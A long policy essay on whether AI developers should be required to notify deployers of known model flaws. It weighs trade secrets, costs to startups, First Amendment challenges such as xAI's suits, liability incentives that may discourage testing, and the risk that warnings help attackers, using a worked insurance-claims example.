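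Such a rule would still leave some penalties for disclosure. Like the cigarette makers, all three developers could lose sales if buyers turn away from the product altogether, though that is hard to object to if the buyers are better informed. A developer outside the law's reach could also stay silent and look better than competitors that have to disclose.

A disclosure requirement would also put developers who test more at a disadvantage, because they find more flaws. If two models have ten serious flaws each, and one developer finds eight while the other finds two, the first will send four times as many notices. Its model may then look worse to buyers, which could discourage testing. Developers could reduce this problem by stating in each notice how much testing they did, but a busy buyer may only count the notices.

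Fear for its reputation may also lead a company to reduce a problem it has to report. California requires large companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, and business groups have challenged the requirement in court. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the appeals court credited studies in which requiring companies to report their own emissions and those from their purchased energy reduced emissions by about 7% to 8%. Mandatory reporting may affect model flaws differently, since they are harder for a company to measure than fuel use.

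### Trade secrets

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The most prominent claim that AI disclosure laws destroy such secrets comes from Elon Musk's AI company, xAI (now SpaceXAI). It is suing over AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. According to Simpson's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), xAI argues that developers select their datasets to gain an advantage over competitors and that the datasets "are valuable precisely because they are not public".

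Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* lists what xAI considers secret, including the sources and sizes of its datasets, the types of data and how they serve the model's purpose. xAI also argues that forced disclosure is a taking of property, which the US Constitution forbids without compensation.

These secrets all concern how a developer made its model, whereas a flaw notice mainly describes what the model does. The table shows where the two overlap.

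| Part of a flaw notice | Could it reveal a secret? |
|---|---|
| Affected versions and dates | Rarely. It may expose a silent update, which is more embarrassing than useful to competitors |
| The faulty behaviour and how often it occurs | Rarely. A competitor with an account could often measure it |
| The cause | Often. It may identify a dataset or a training method |
| How the developer found the flaw | Sometimes. Private test questions and tools can be valuable |
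| The safeguards already in place | Often. The settings of a filter may also help attackers |
| What the deployer should do | Rarely. The advice is mostly about the deployer's own procedures |

The insurance case provides a way to test whether a useful notice can leave the secrets out. An invented notice that holds nothing back might read:

> Versions 3.1 and 3.2, in service since 4 March, wrongly mark 3% of claims in non-native English as suspicious, compared with 1% of other claims. Four in ten of the model's fraud examples came from one insurer's archive of disputed claims, which contained too many claims by non-native writers. We found the gap by using our rewriting tool to produce native and non-native versions of 10,000 claims. Version 3.3, due on 9 June, will give the archive less weight. Until you move to it, have a second person check marked claims before you delay payment, and reopen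 claims marked since 4 March.

A version without the dataset, the testing tool and the method of repair might read:

> Versions 3.1 and 3.2, in service since 4 March, wrongly mark 3% of claims in non-native English as suspicious, compared with 1% of other claims. We tested 10,000 claims of each kind. Version 3.3, due on 9 June, should reduce the gap. Until you upgrade, have a second person check marked claims before you delay payment, and reopen claims marked since 4 March.

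An insurer could take the same steps after reading either notice. But an insurer that knew about the archive might also ask whether other groups were over-represented there, and judge for itself whether giving the archive less weight was likely to work. A developer that leaves the archive out could make up for part of this loss by listing the other groups it has tested. It could also give a regulator the full explanation in confidence. Under the EU AI Act, regulators similarly get a fuller technical file than companies that build on a model do.

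Other flaws would be harder to describe safely. If a model repeats passages from a confidential dataset, an accurate description of the flaw may identify the dataset. Disclosing many individual outputs also reveals more about a model than stating how often the flaw occurs. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, raised this concern about draft Colorado rules that would let people see the scores an AI system had given them. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) warned that someone could use such scores to work out a model's logic. A flaw notice can usually avoid this risk by giving the flaw's rate and a few invented examples.

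Trade secrets are therefore a good reason to let developers leave causes and methods out of a notice, but not to let them withhold the whole notice, at least for flaws like the language gap.

### The cost to small developers

Perault objects to disclosure laws mainly because they burden startups more than large companies. Much of the work of gathering and checking the information is the same whatever the company's size. If it cost $300,000 a year, a startup with revenue of $3 million would spend 10% of that on it, while a company with revenue of $3 billion would spend 0.01%. A startup may also have no lawyer on staff, and it might face different rules in each of the 50 states. Perault expects the laws to leave fewer, larger companies in the market.

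The logic is sound, but its importance depends on the actual cost, which Perault does not estimate. Crenshaw complains that Colorado's Department of Law has published no quantitative analysis of what its draft rules would cost businesses. Crenshaw also asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations or, failing that, a grace period or staged dates. Such a delay would help small developers prepare without changing their eventual obligations.

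Whether a notice is worth its cost depends more on how many people it can help than on the cost itself. Suppose the insurance developer spends 100 hours on its notice at $150 an hour, or $15,000. With 2,000 insurers, the flaw wrongly delays 400,000 claims a month, so the notice costs less than four cents per claim delayed in one month. A small developer with five insurers would pay the same $15,000 for a flaw that delays 1,000 claims a month, or $15 per claim. That may still be worth paying, but the case is much weaker, and for a minor flaw the notice could cost more than the harm.

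Startups would also benefit from notices, since many build on models that other companies trained. These startups are deployers, and they are even less able than an insurer to test the model. Tech Policy Press' *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* similarly argues that companies using AI hiring tools can't assess their legal exposure without some transparency. Perault would require only developers of base models, the general models that others adapt, to publish a fact sheet, and would exempt startups that merely adjust one. A notice law with the same exemption would spare many of the companies Perault wants to protect, though an adapted model can acquire flaws that the original developer has never seen.

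A size threshold could also protect small developers. California's emissions law covers only companies with annual revenue above $1 billion, and a companion law on climate risk starts at $500 million, according to WilmerHale. But revenue is a crude measure of the harm a model can do, since a developer with a dozen employees might supply all 2,000 insurers. A threshold based on how many people's claims, loans or job applications the model affects would work better, but a developer that sells through a host may not know that number. It may be simpler to keep the duty for serious flaws and give small developers a shorter form and more time.

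Perault's fact sheet is a short form that might list the model's release date, training data cutoff, supported languages and scores on standard tests, along with the location of the company's headquarters and a link to the terms of service. The developer would have to update the sheet if it knew that a material part had changed or was incorrect. That is a significant concession, because it means that knowledge gained after release can create a legal duty to disclose.

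The sheet would still omit the insurance flaw. It would correctly list English as a supported language, and an average score on a standard test could be accurate without showing the gap. A flaw notice could be just as short, and it would reach the insurer.

### Free speech and compelled disclosure

In the United States, a law that forces companies to disclose facts also has to satisfy the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people or companies speak. xAI has challenged AI laws in California and Colorado on First Amendment grounds.

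American courts apply one of three tests, depending on the kind of speech. The most lenient comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). A lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require him to mention those costs. Under *Zauderer*, the state may require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate aim and not unduly burdensome.

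The intermediate test, from the case *Central Hudson*, requires a law on commercial speech to directly advance a substantial public interest and go no further than necessary. Strict scrutiny, which few laws survive, applies to most compelled speech outside commerce and requires a law to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court limited the lenient *Zauderer* test. California had ordered licensed pregnancy centres, many of them opposed to abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court refused to apply the test because the notice concerned services the centres did not provide and because abortion was a controversial subject. But it said it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings, or factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products. A notice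 about known model flaws looks much more like those disclosures than like California's notice.

#### The California suit

xAI sued California on 29 December 2025, three days before the training-data law took effect. In March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to block the law while the case continued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of the ruling. Bernal found that the law probably regulated commercial speech, because it gave people information they could use to choose between models. He applied *Central Hudson*, partly because the Supreme Court had rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning but not a likelihood.

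xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, or S.T.O.P., supports the law in a brief that compares the summary to an ingredient label and argues that it easily passes *Zauderer*. As of 28 November 2026 the court had not published a decision, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reported.

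#### The Colorado suit

xAI sued Colorado on 9 April 2026 over a law that required developers and deployers to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026) sets out the claims. On free speech, xAI argued that the law would force it to change the training and outputs of its chatbot, Grok, to suit the state's opinions, and to make statements about how it reduces bias. It also argued that the law was too vague, regulated conduct outside Colorado and denied people equal protection.

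On 24 April the US Justice Department moved to join the case on xAI's side, but it relied on equal protection and left the free speech argument to xAI. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) reports the department's argument that making companies liable for unequal results would push them to discriminate to even out those results. That objection has little force against a flaw notice. The insurance developer would only have to report that its model makes more mistakes on one group's claims, and each insurer could respond by checking marked claims more carefully, whichever group they come from.

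The case then stalled when xAI agreed to wait for the state's attorney general to finish writing rules before it asked for an injunction. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* reports that a magistrate judge suspended enforcement, so companies cannot be investigated or penalized for any violation that occurs up to 14 days after a decision on that request. Colorado's legislature has since replaced the law. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* notes that the new version drops many of the disputed provisions, which may leave the court with little or nothing to decide. The rules for the new law were still in draft in late October, although its obligations are due to begin on 1 January 2027.

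#### How a flaw notice would fare

The emissions case, *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, may be the most useful guide to whether requiring a flaw notice would be constitutional. On 9 November 2026, a divided Ninth Circuit panel found that requiring companies to state the emissions from their own operations and purchased energy was probably constitutional. It found that it was probably unconstitutional to require them to estimate their suppliers' and customers' emissions or, under the companion law, to assess how climate change might affect their business. The ruling is preliminary, and the parties can still contest the final outcome.

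The first requirement passed the intermediate test because the reports were factual, concerned the companies' own operations and mattered to investors. WilmerHale quotes the court as saying that "emissions disclosures function like product warnings in capital markets". According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), one of the others failed because companies would have had to collect their suppliers' and customers' figures or rely on industry averages, and neither method was accurate enough. It says the climate assessments failed because they required predictions and value judgments on a politically disputed subject.

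The short version of the insurance notice resembles the first kind of report. In it, the developer tells paying customers what its own model did in its own test. Bernal thought that information for potential buyers was commercial speech, so a message to existing buyers should qualify more easily. The public interest is also clear, because insurers need the information to avoid delaying valid claims. In the emissions case, the companies argued that the state could have made its own estimates, and the court rejected this argument under the intermediate test. The argument would be even weaker for a flaw that only the developer has measured.

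A law that required more could lose these advantages. If the developer had to estimate how many claimants had lost money, it would depend on the insurers' figures, the same problem that arose with the suppliers' emissions. A required forecast of the harm over the next five years would resemble the climate assessments. Requiring the developer to describe the gap as "discrimination" would force it to pass judgment on itself, and the court stressed in the emissions ruling that no company had to accept blame or endorse the state's policies.

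The broad definition of a flaw creates a similar difficulty because it includes breaches of an implied policy. A developer could object that the state was making it admit to breaking a policy it had never adopted. Legislators could avoid this objection by requiring a notice when a measured error passes a stated threshold, whatever the developer calls it.

Sending the notice privately would not entirely avoid First Amendment limits. Perault cites *NetChoice v. Bonta*, in which the Ninth Circuit blocked a requirement to assess risks to children. The court held that the First Amendment also limits reports that only the government sees. Perault argues that making developers speculate about "potential bias" would fail for the same reason. That is probably right, but reporting a measured difference in error rates would not require developers to speculate.

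Courts can still disagree about what is factual. The Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that required social media companies to report on how they moderate content, because it made them express views on disputed subjects. In August 2026 a federal judge in New York dismissed a challenge to a similar law there because he considered the required information "purely factual and uncontroversial" (Stempel, 2026, *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Elon Musk's X*). A requirement to report an error rate is easier to defend than a requirement to report what a company treats as hate speech, but a developer could still dispute how the state wants it to measure the rate.

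The pending California appeal could change these prospects, because xAI wants the Ninth Circuit to apply strict scrutiny. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI could endanger nearly any disclosure law. A spokesperson for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supports California, told Transformer that xAI's chance of winning was "probably pretty low". Even the intermediate test would give companies firmer grounds to sue than *Zauderer* does, and a suit can delay a law for months, leaving deployers without the notices.

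## Liability and whether a duty to disclose discourages testing

A flaw notice is a dated, written statement that a product has a fault, so it would be useful evidence for a lawyer suing the developer. Fear of lawsuits therefore gives developers a reason to stay silent, apart from worries about reputation or trade secrets. A law could override that fear by requiring notices. But if the law covers only flaws that developers know about, they can avoid the requirement by not looking for flaws.

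### What a notice can prove in court

Suppose a health insurer uses the model from the insurance case, and the model wrongly flags a claim for urgent surgery written by a non-native English speaker. The operation happens late, and the patient's condition worsens. Under American law, the patient could sue the developer on three main grounds.

In a negligence claim, the patient must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. A notice helps with both, because its date shows when the developer knew of the flaw and its error rates help to establish the cause. At the rates in the insurance case, 3% against 1%, about two in three of the wrongly marked non-native claims would have gone through without the flaw. That meets the usual test in civil courts, which is whether something was more likely than not the cause.

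In a claim for failure to warn, the patient argues that the developer knew or should have known of a danger and gave no adequate warning. One version of this claim rests on the post-sale duty to warn. The notice is also the developer's best defence against a failure-to-warn claim, at least for insurance claims delayed after the insurer received it. A developer that gave no notice could argue that the insurer would have ignored a warning anyway. But *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) explains that courts sometimes presume that people would have heeded a warning. Courts might extend that presumption to an insurer.

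Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product pays for the harm it causes, however careful the maker was. American courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product, although a federal court in Florida treated chatbots as products in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). The developer's knowledge should matter less under strict liability, but Ramakrishnan points out that it can still increase the damages. Evidence that a company knew of a risk may lead to larger awards for pain and suffering, and to punitive damages, which are added to compensation to punish the defendant.

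Lawyers advise companies to be careful about what their staff write about flaws. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes a legal guide's warning that an engineer's email about a possible design fault may later implicate the company. It cites *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981), the Ford Pinto case, which the company lost after its staff had discussed a risk in writing. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes similar behaviour in cyber insurance, where companies suppress the findings of investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence. If a developer's staff avoid writing about a flaw for this reason, the developer may have nothing to put in a notice, and the engineers who could repair the flaw may not hear of it.

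### When silence costs more

Silence protects the developer only while its records stay private. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other during discovery. If the developer measured the language gap in March and had told nobody by December, the patient's lawyers could show a jury the March report. By December, the flaw would have wrongly delayed 3.6 million claims across the 2,000 insurers. The developer would look very much like a defendant who consciously disregarded a known and substantial risk, which is the conduct punitive damages are meant to punish.

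A developer might still decide to stay silent. Suppose disclosing a flaw would bring $4 million in claims, while silence would cost nothing if the report stayed secret and $20 million if it came out. Silence is cheaper on average if the chance of exposure is below 20%. Punitive damages do little to encourage disclosure if victims never suspect that a model was involved, because they won't sue or ask for the documents.

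The current lawsuits against OpenAI over suicides show that records of testing can help either side. The complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025) alleges that the company compressed months of planned safety evaluation of GPT-4o into one week. OpenAI answers that it tested the model thoroughly, including for effects on users' mental health, and that the model passed. Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers instead say that they took reasonable precautions, which is hard to prove without records.

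### Whether disclosure brings more claims

Hospitals have long had the same fear about admitting medical errors. But in July 2001 the University of Michigan Health System began to admit fault and offer compensation whenever its own investigation found an error. If it found none, it explained why and defended the claim. By February 2003 it had integrated the programme with its patient safety work. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) compared claims from 1995 to 2007.

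| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per 100,000 patient encounters (monthly average) | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per 100,000 patient encounters (monthly average) | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Claims without a lawsuit per 100,000 patient encounters (monthly average) | 4.90 | 3.77 |
| Liability costs per $1,000 of operating revenue (monthly average) | $18.91 | $7.78 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |
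| Average cost of a lawsuit | $405,921 | $228,308 |

The first four rows compare the period before July 2001 with the period after February 2003, and the last two compare it with the whole period from July 2001 onward. Lawsuits fell by about two thirds. The smaller drop in other claims could be due to chance.

The study had no control group, so it cannot show that the programme caused the fall. Malpractice claims were declining across Michigan in the later years anyway. The hospital employed its own doctors, insured itself through its own company and often accepted legal responsibility in its own name, which many hospitals do not do. The hospital also did not record which claims began with a patient's complaint and which with its own disclosure. Kachalia and colleagues therefore conclude only that a hospital can run such a programme without raising its total claims and costs.

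Evidence from Pennsylvania, where a 2002 law was meant to make hospitals disclose errors, is less encouraging. *Breaking the Silence*, a study of nurses in Saudi Arabia, summarises research which found that disclosed claims settled for much more than undisclosed ones and that the number of claims per 1,000 admissions did not change. Hospitals may have been more willing to disclose serious errors, which would explain part of the difference in settlements.

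The comparison with AI is loose. Michigan offered patients money as well as disclosure, and a flaw notice comes with no money. Patients also usually know that something went wrong, while a claimant whose payment is late may never suspect that a model caused the delay, so disclosing the flaw could prompt lawsuits that nobody would otherwise have brought. Still, the Michigan figures weaken the assumption that admitting a fault must cost more than hiding it.

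### The new European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 product liability law and applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. It imposes strict liability and lists software as a product, settling a question that American courts have left open. The preamble, in the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), adds that software is a product whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and that providers of AI systems count as manufacturers. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product, so a developer can be liable even if an insurer built the claims system around the developer's model. Neither can use "as is" terms to limit what it owes an injured person.

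The directive covers a narrower range of harm. It applies to death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for professional purposes, and the loss or corruption of data that is not used professionally. Only individuals can claim. Pure economic loss and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves, so the insurers and most victims of the language gap would get nothing. The surgery patient might have a claim, but only if a court accepted that a delayed payment was a failure of safety.

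#### Evidence

A claimant who makes a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. If the defendant does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective, though the defendant can rebut this presumption. A developer that has measured a flaw and hidden it would therefore have to hand over its results or try to prove that its product was not defective.

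A developer that never ran the test has no results to disclose. According to the preamble, a court can make a defendant compile new documents from evidence it already has, but this does not seem to include running a new experiment. However, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, claimants need only show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The court will then presume it unless the defendant rebuts the presumption.

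#### Control after the sale

Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that a defect probably arose after they released the product. The directive removes that defence when the defect comes from software, a software update or the lack of an update needed for safety, as long as the product is still within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control if it can supply updates. A developer that serves its own model clearly can, so if an unannounced update made the model worse, the developer could not defend itself by showing that the original version was sound. It is less clear whether a developer still controls weights that a customer has downloaded.

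The directive also excuses a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, although member states may restrict this defence. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, rather than what the company knew. Comparing two groups of claims is well within that knowledge, so a developer could not use this defence just because it had never made the comparison.

#### Warnings and recalls

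Under the directive, a warning does not make a defective product safe. If the developer sent a notice and the insurer ignored it, the developer would still owe the patient full compensation, though it might later recover some of the money from the insurer. But because the developer pays for each injury whether or not it gave notice, it saves money whenever a notice prevents one. Recalling or updating the product also carries only a limited legal risk. A court may take a recall into account, but a recall does not create a presumption that the product was defective, and an update does not in itself show that the earlier version was defective.

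### Why a developer might prefer not to know

A duty to disclose can discourage testing, because a developer can avoid having to report a flaw by not testing for it. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) analyzes the consequences with a mathematical model.

Each firm in the model sells a different product and does not know at first how much harm the product will cause. It can pay for a test to find out, and tests cost some firms more than others. A firm that knows the harm can prove it to buyers. Buyers know the general spread of harm across products but can't see whether a particular firm has tested, so they have to guess when a firm is silent.

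Under voluntary disclosure, firms publish good results and hide bad ones. Buyers allow for this, and the harm they expect from a silent firm is an average over the two kinds of firm that say nothing:

expected harm if silent = *q* × (average harm of all products) + (1 − *q*) × (average harm of the products with hidden results)

Here *q* is the share of silent firms that have not tested. Suppose that harm per customer is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, and that half the firms have tested. Buyers then expect $59 of harm per customer from any silent firm, so tested firms with less harm than that publish their results and those with more stay silent. About 71% of the silent firms have not tested (*q* ≈ 0.71) and average $50 of harm, while the other 29% have tested and average $79, which gives the overall average of $59. As in Dye's theory, firms with bad results can stay silent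 because buyers can't tell them apart from firms that have not tested.

Under mandatory disclosure, silence means that a firm has not tested, so buyers expect only $50. Firms test less under this rule for two reasons. A firm that tests can no longer hide a bad result, and a firm that does not test no longer gets a lower price because buyers suspect it of hiding one. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that, without liability, either rule can be better for society, because mandatory disclosure makes better use of existing information and voluntary disclosure produces more of it. They could not find a simple condition for when each rule is better.

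This is a serious objection to a disclosure law, but it is a weaker argument for silence than it seems. Under the voluntary rule, developers run more tests but share the results with buyers only when they are good, so some insurers would learn that a model has no language gap, but none would be warned that it has one. However, the theoretical model leaves out repair. A developer that privately discovers a flaw may fix it without telling anyone, and that benefit is lost if it never runs the test.

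Firms may test too little even without this effect. If demand is linear, a firm under mandatory disclosure gains half as much from a test as society does, because its customers keep part of the benefit. It will therefore skip any test that costs more than half its value to society.

#### How liability changes the result

Negligence liability leaves the conclusion unchanged in this model. Courts set the right standard of care, but it covers only how the product is made. Every firm meets that standard and pays no damages, so buyers bear the harm as they would without liability. If courts also treated a failure to test as negligent, a firm that chose not to test would risk liability.

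Under strict liability the two disclosure rules have the same effect. Buyers know they will be fully compensated, so a bad test result does not put them off. The firm still wants to know the risk so that it can set a price that covers the compensation. Polinsky and Shavell then consider customers who can take precautions, as an insurer can by adding a human check. A strictly liable firm wants those customers to know even the worst results, because it pays for the accidents they could prevent.

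That is a strong argument for combining disclosure with strict liability, but strict liability is at best a partial solution. The argument depends on the developer paying for all the harm, which won't happen if the law excludes financial loss, victims never sue or the damages would exceed everything the developer owns. Ramakrishnan adds that strict liability can itself discourage research into risks, because any evidence that a product causes harm then costs its maker more.

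In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) found that a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory. Testing is free in their model, so under a voluntary rule buyers assume that a silent seller has tested and disliked the result. The seller therefore does better to test and publish. Under a disclosure law, buyers instead infer that a law-abiding seller that says nothing has not tested. When testing is costly, as in Polinsky and Shavell's model, buyers can't be as sure what silence means, and voluntary disclosure works less well.

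### A worked example

Suppose a developer is considering a test for a flaw that its model has a 30% chance of having. The test costs 3, a clean result would bring in 10 in extra sales, and disclosing a flaw would cost 20. The units could be hundreds of thousands of dollars. Customers can't tell a developer that hides a bad result from one that hasn't tested, so both get 0 before the cost of the test.

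| Rule | Result of not testing | Result of testing |
|---|---|---|
| The developer may hide a flaw | 0 | 0.7 × 10 − 3 = +4 |
| The developer must disclose a flaw | 0 | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 − 3 = −2 |
| The developer must disclose a flaw and faces an expected penalty of 2.5 for not testing | −2.5 | −2 |

The developer tests under the first rule but not under the second. An expected penalty above 2 for not testing makes the test worthwhile again. If a regulator checks one developer in five, a fine of more than 10 is enough.

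The objection is strongest for the riskiest models, whose developers have the least reason to test. With the same figures, a developer under the second rule tests only if the chance of a flaw is below about 23%. But testing would still pay if it cost less than 1, and many comparisons on a language model are cheap for the company that runs it.

If the duty covers only versions that customers have used, a developer that tests before release can repair any flaws it finds without sending a notice. Suppose the repair costs 5. Testing early then yields 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 − 3 = +2.5, before counting any extra sales of the repaired model. A duty to disclose could therefore lead developers to do some testing earlier instead of skipping it, although flaws that appear only in real use would still go unexamined.

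The example also assumes that the developer can stay ignorant of the flaw. But users complain and outside researchers publish their findings, so a flaw can become known even if the developer never tests for it. Developers also have to test their models to improve them. A duty to disclose is most likely to discourage narrow tests that don't help sell the model and that outsiders are unlikely to run, and the language comparison may well be one of those.

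There is little direct evidence on how AI developers respond to such incentives. Ramakrishnan expects the temptation to be stronger for them than for makers of cars or chemicals, whose regulators can punish a failure to test or report, but also warns against assuming that developers act purely from self-interest. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) cites two encouraging results from public disclosure. US mines had fewer injuries once their operators had to report on safety to investors, and AI providers reduced gaps in their systems' error rates after an outside audit revealed them. But neither group could have avoided bad results by choosing not to test, because mine accidents are obvious without testing and an outsider ran the audit.

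### How the law could keep developers testing

#### A "should have known" standard

A law can treat a developer as knowing whatever a reasonable developer would have found. US consumer product rules do this with what a firm would have learned by looking into complaints. A "should have known" standard also makes a disclosure duty easier to enforce. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state can at least sometimes find out what a firm knows. Under this standard the state has less need to find that out, because it can ask what a competent test would have shown.

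If the standard is enforced only through lawsuits, the damages have to be large. In the example, a suit can succeed only if the model has the flaw, which happens 30% of the time, so the extra damages must average more than 6.7 for each flawed model. If only one flaw in ten leads to a judgment, the extra damages in each judgment must exceed 67, more than three times the cost of disclosing. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider damages of this kind, beyond full compensation, for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to discover and disclose harm. But according to the article, probably no change to liability rules can fully repair the incentives.

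The standard is also vague. Thousands of comparisons between groups of users are possible, and a court looking back after an injury may think the crucial one was obvious. Casper and colleagues propose that courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its peers. A developer selling to insurers would then have to explain why it didn't test for language gaps if most of its peers did, but if none did, courts would excuse them all.

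*No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) models firms that investors can sue for hiding bad news. In the model, the threat of lawsuits leads firms to disclose less good news, presumably because investors take silence as a good sign. Even so, stricter law could be an efficient way to get information to the market.

#### Required testing

The most direct way to keep a disclosure duty from discouraging tests is to require the tests. Polinsky and Shavell accept that mandatory disclosure would be desirable if the government could perfectly regulate how firms gather information, but their examples show that real rules fall far short of this. US law requires bicycle makers to test brakes for a rider of 150 pounds, but not for anyone heavier. It requires mattress makers to test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but not to test whether the smoke is poisonous.

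A list of required AI tests would have similar gaps and need frequent revision. It could still include comparisons that regulators already know are important, such as error rates by language background in models sold for handling claims. Casper and colleagues would require developers to document their own risk assessments and commission independent ones, so keeping no records would break the law. They argue that companies take more care when courts and the public can inspect their documents.

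Outside testers help because a developer cannot avoid knowing what they report to it. But they need access and some protection from the companies they examine. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 calling for a safe harbour, which would legally protect people who test models in the public interest.

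Deployers can also test AI systems. In *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) compared liability for AI developers with liability for the companies that operate their systems, and found that making operators liable can be desirable only if it leads them to monitor the system. An insurer that deploys an AI system would find monitoring much easier if the developer had told it which claims to check.

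#### Reports that are not admissions

A law can also reduce the loss from disclosing a flaw by providing that a notice is not an admission of fault or that a claimant may not use it as evidence. In the example, testing becomes worthwhile under a duty to disclose once this loss falls from 20 to below about 13.3.

Apology laws are the closest precedent. Many American states bar patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence in a malpractice suit. *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics* summarises research by Ho and Liu, who found that malpractice payments were 13% (about $32,000) lower in states with such a law. This suggests that the protection reduces what a doctor stands to lose. It does not show that patients were better off, since some injured people may have received too little.

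Such a rule should therefore prevent the notice from being used as a confession but allow the facts behind it to be used in court. The surgery patient could still demand the developer's test results and use them to prove the flaw. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested safe harbours to encourage companies to report risks early. Broader protection could go too far, because developers who owed nothing for the harm itself would have less reason to prevent it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns against blanket immunity for companies that obtain a safety certificate. If the protection required prompt notice, a developer could not claim it after months of silence.

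How much this would help depends on how much of the loss from disclosing a flaw comes from lawsuits. If lawsuits account for 8 of the 20 that a disclosed flaw costs the developer, and the rule removes all 8, the loss falls to 12 and the developer tests. If lawsuits account for only 5 and lost sales for the other 15, the developer still loses 15 and won't test unless there is also a penalty or a testing requirement.

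## Whether warning deployers also helps attackers

Even a developer that doesn't fear lawsuits might hesitate to send some flaw notices, because describing a weakness can help someone exploit it. A notice sent to 2,000 insurers is also hard to keep secret. If each insurer independently has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking it, perhaps through a hacked mailbox or a careless employee, the chance of at least one leak is about 86% (1 − 0.999^2,000).

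In computer security, the usual answer to this problem is coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw tells the people who can fix it and publishes the details later, on an agreed timetable, so the flaw only has to stay secret until a patch is ready. But many model flaws have no quick repair, so developers would be telling thousands of companies about a weakness that remains unfixed. If attackers learned of it, the warning could do more harm than saying nothing.

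The risk of helping attackers is a good reason to limit what a duty to warn requires, but it does not rule out the duty. A law could let developers leave out technical detail, delay the warning for a short fixed period, or warn only the deployers who need to act. Each limit makes the warning less useful to somebody, so a law should allow them only for flaws where a full, immediate warning to every deployer could help attackers.

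### Which flaws an attacker can use

Many flaws cause harm without an attacker, as when the model in the insurance case wrongly flags valid claims by non-native writers. A fraudster who read the notice would learn that the model wrongly flags some honest claimants more often than others, which would be little help in getting a false claim paid. The same is true of a model that invents facts about a medicine. A leak of either notice might embarrass the developer, but it would not put claimants or patients in more danger.

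However, the direction of an error matters. If the model overlooked a certain kind of forged invoice, fraudsters could use a notice describing that error to choose which forgeries to send. Whether a flaw is safe to describe therefore depends on whether someone could gain by triggering it on purpose, not on whether it is called "bias" or "inaccuracy".

How much a notice helps attackers also depends on whether the developer can repair the flaw for everyone at once. In conventional software, customers have to install a patch, and attackers can study the patch to learn how to break into machines that don't have it yet. A developer that serves its own model can make the repair for all its customers at once, so a notice sent afterward gives attackers very little. It can still help them target customers who have chosen to stay on an older version and hosts that run their own copies.

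| | The developer can repair it centrally within days | The developer cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Causes harm without an attacker | Notify at once, so that deployers can correct past decisions | Notify at once, so that deployers can add checks |
| An attacker can exploit it | Repair it first, then notify | Notify early with a mitigation, but leave out the steps to reproduce the flaw |

The objection does not apply to notices about flaws in the top row. For flaws in the bottom row, it justifies delaying notice by a few days when the developer can repair the flaw centrally. It is a serious problem only for exploitable flaws that the developer cannot repair soon. Even then, secrecy helps less if attackers are already using the flaw.

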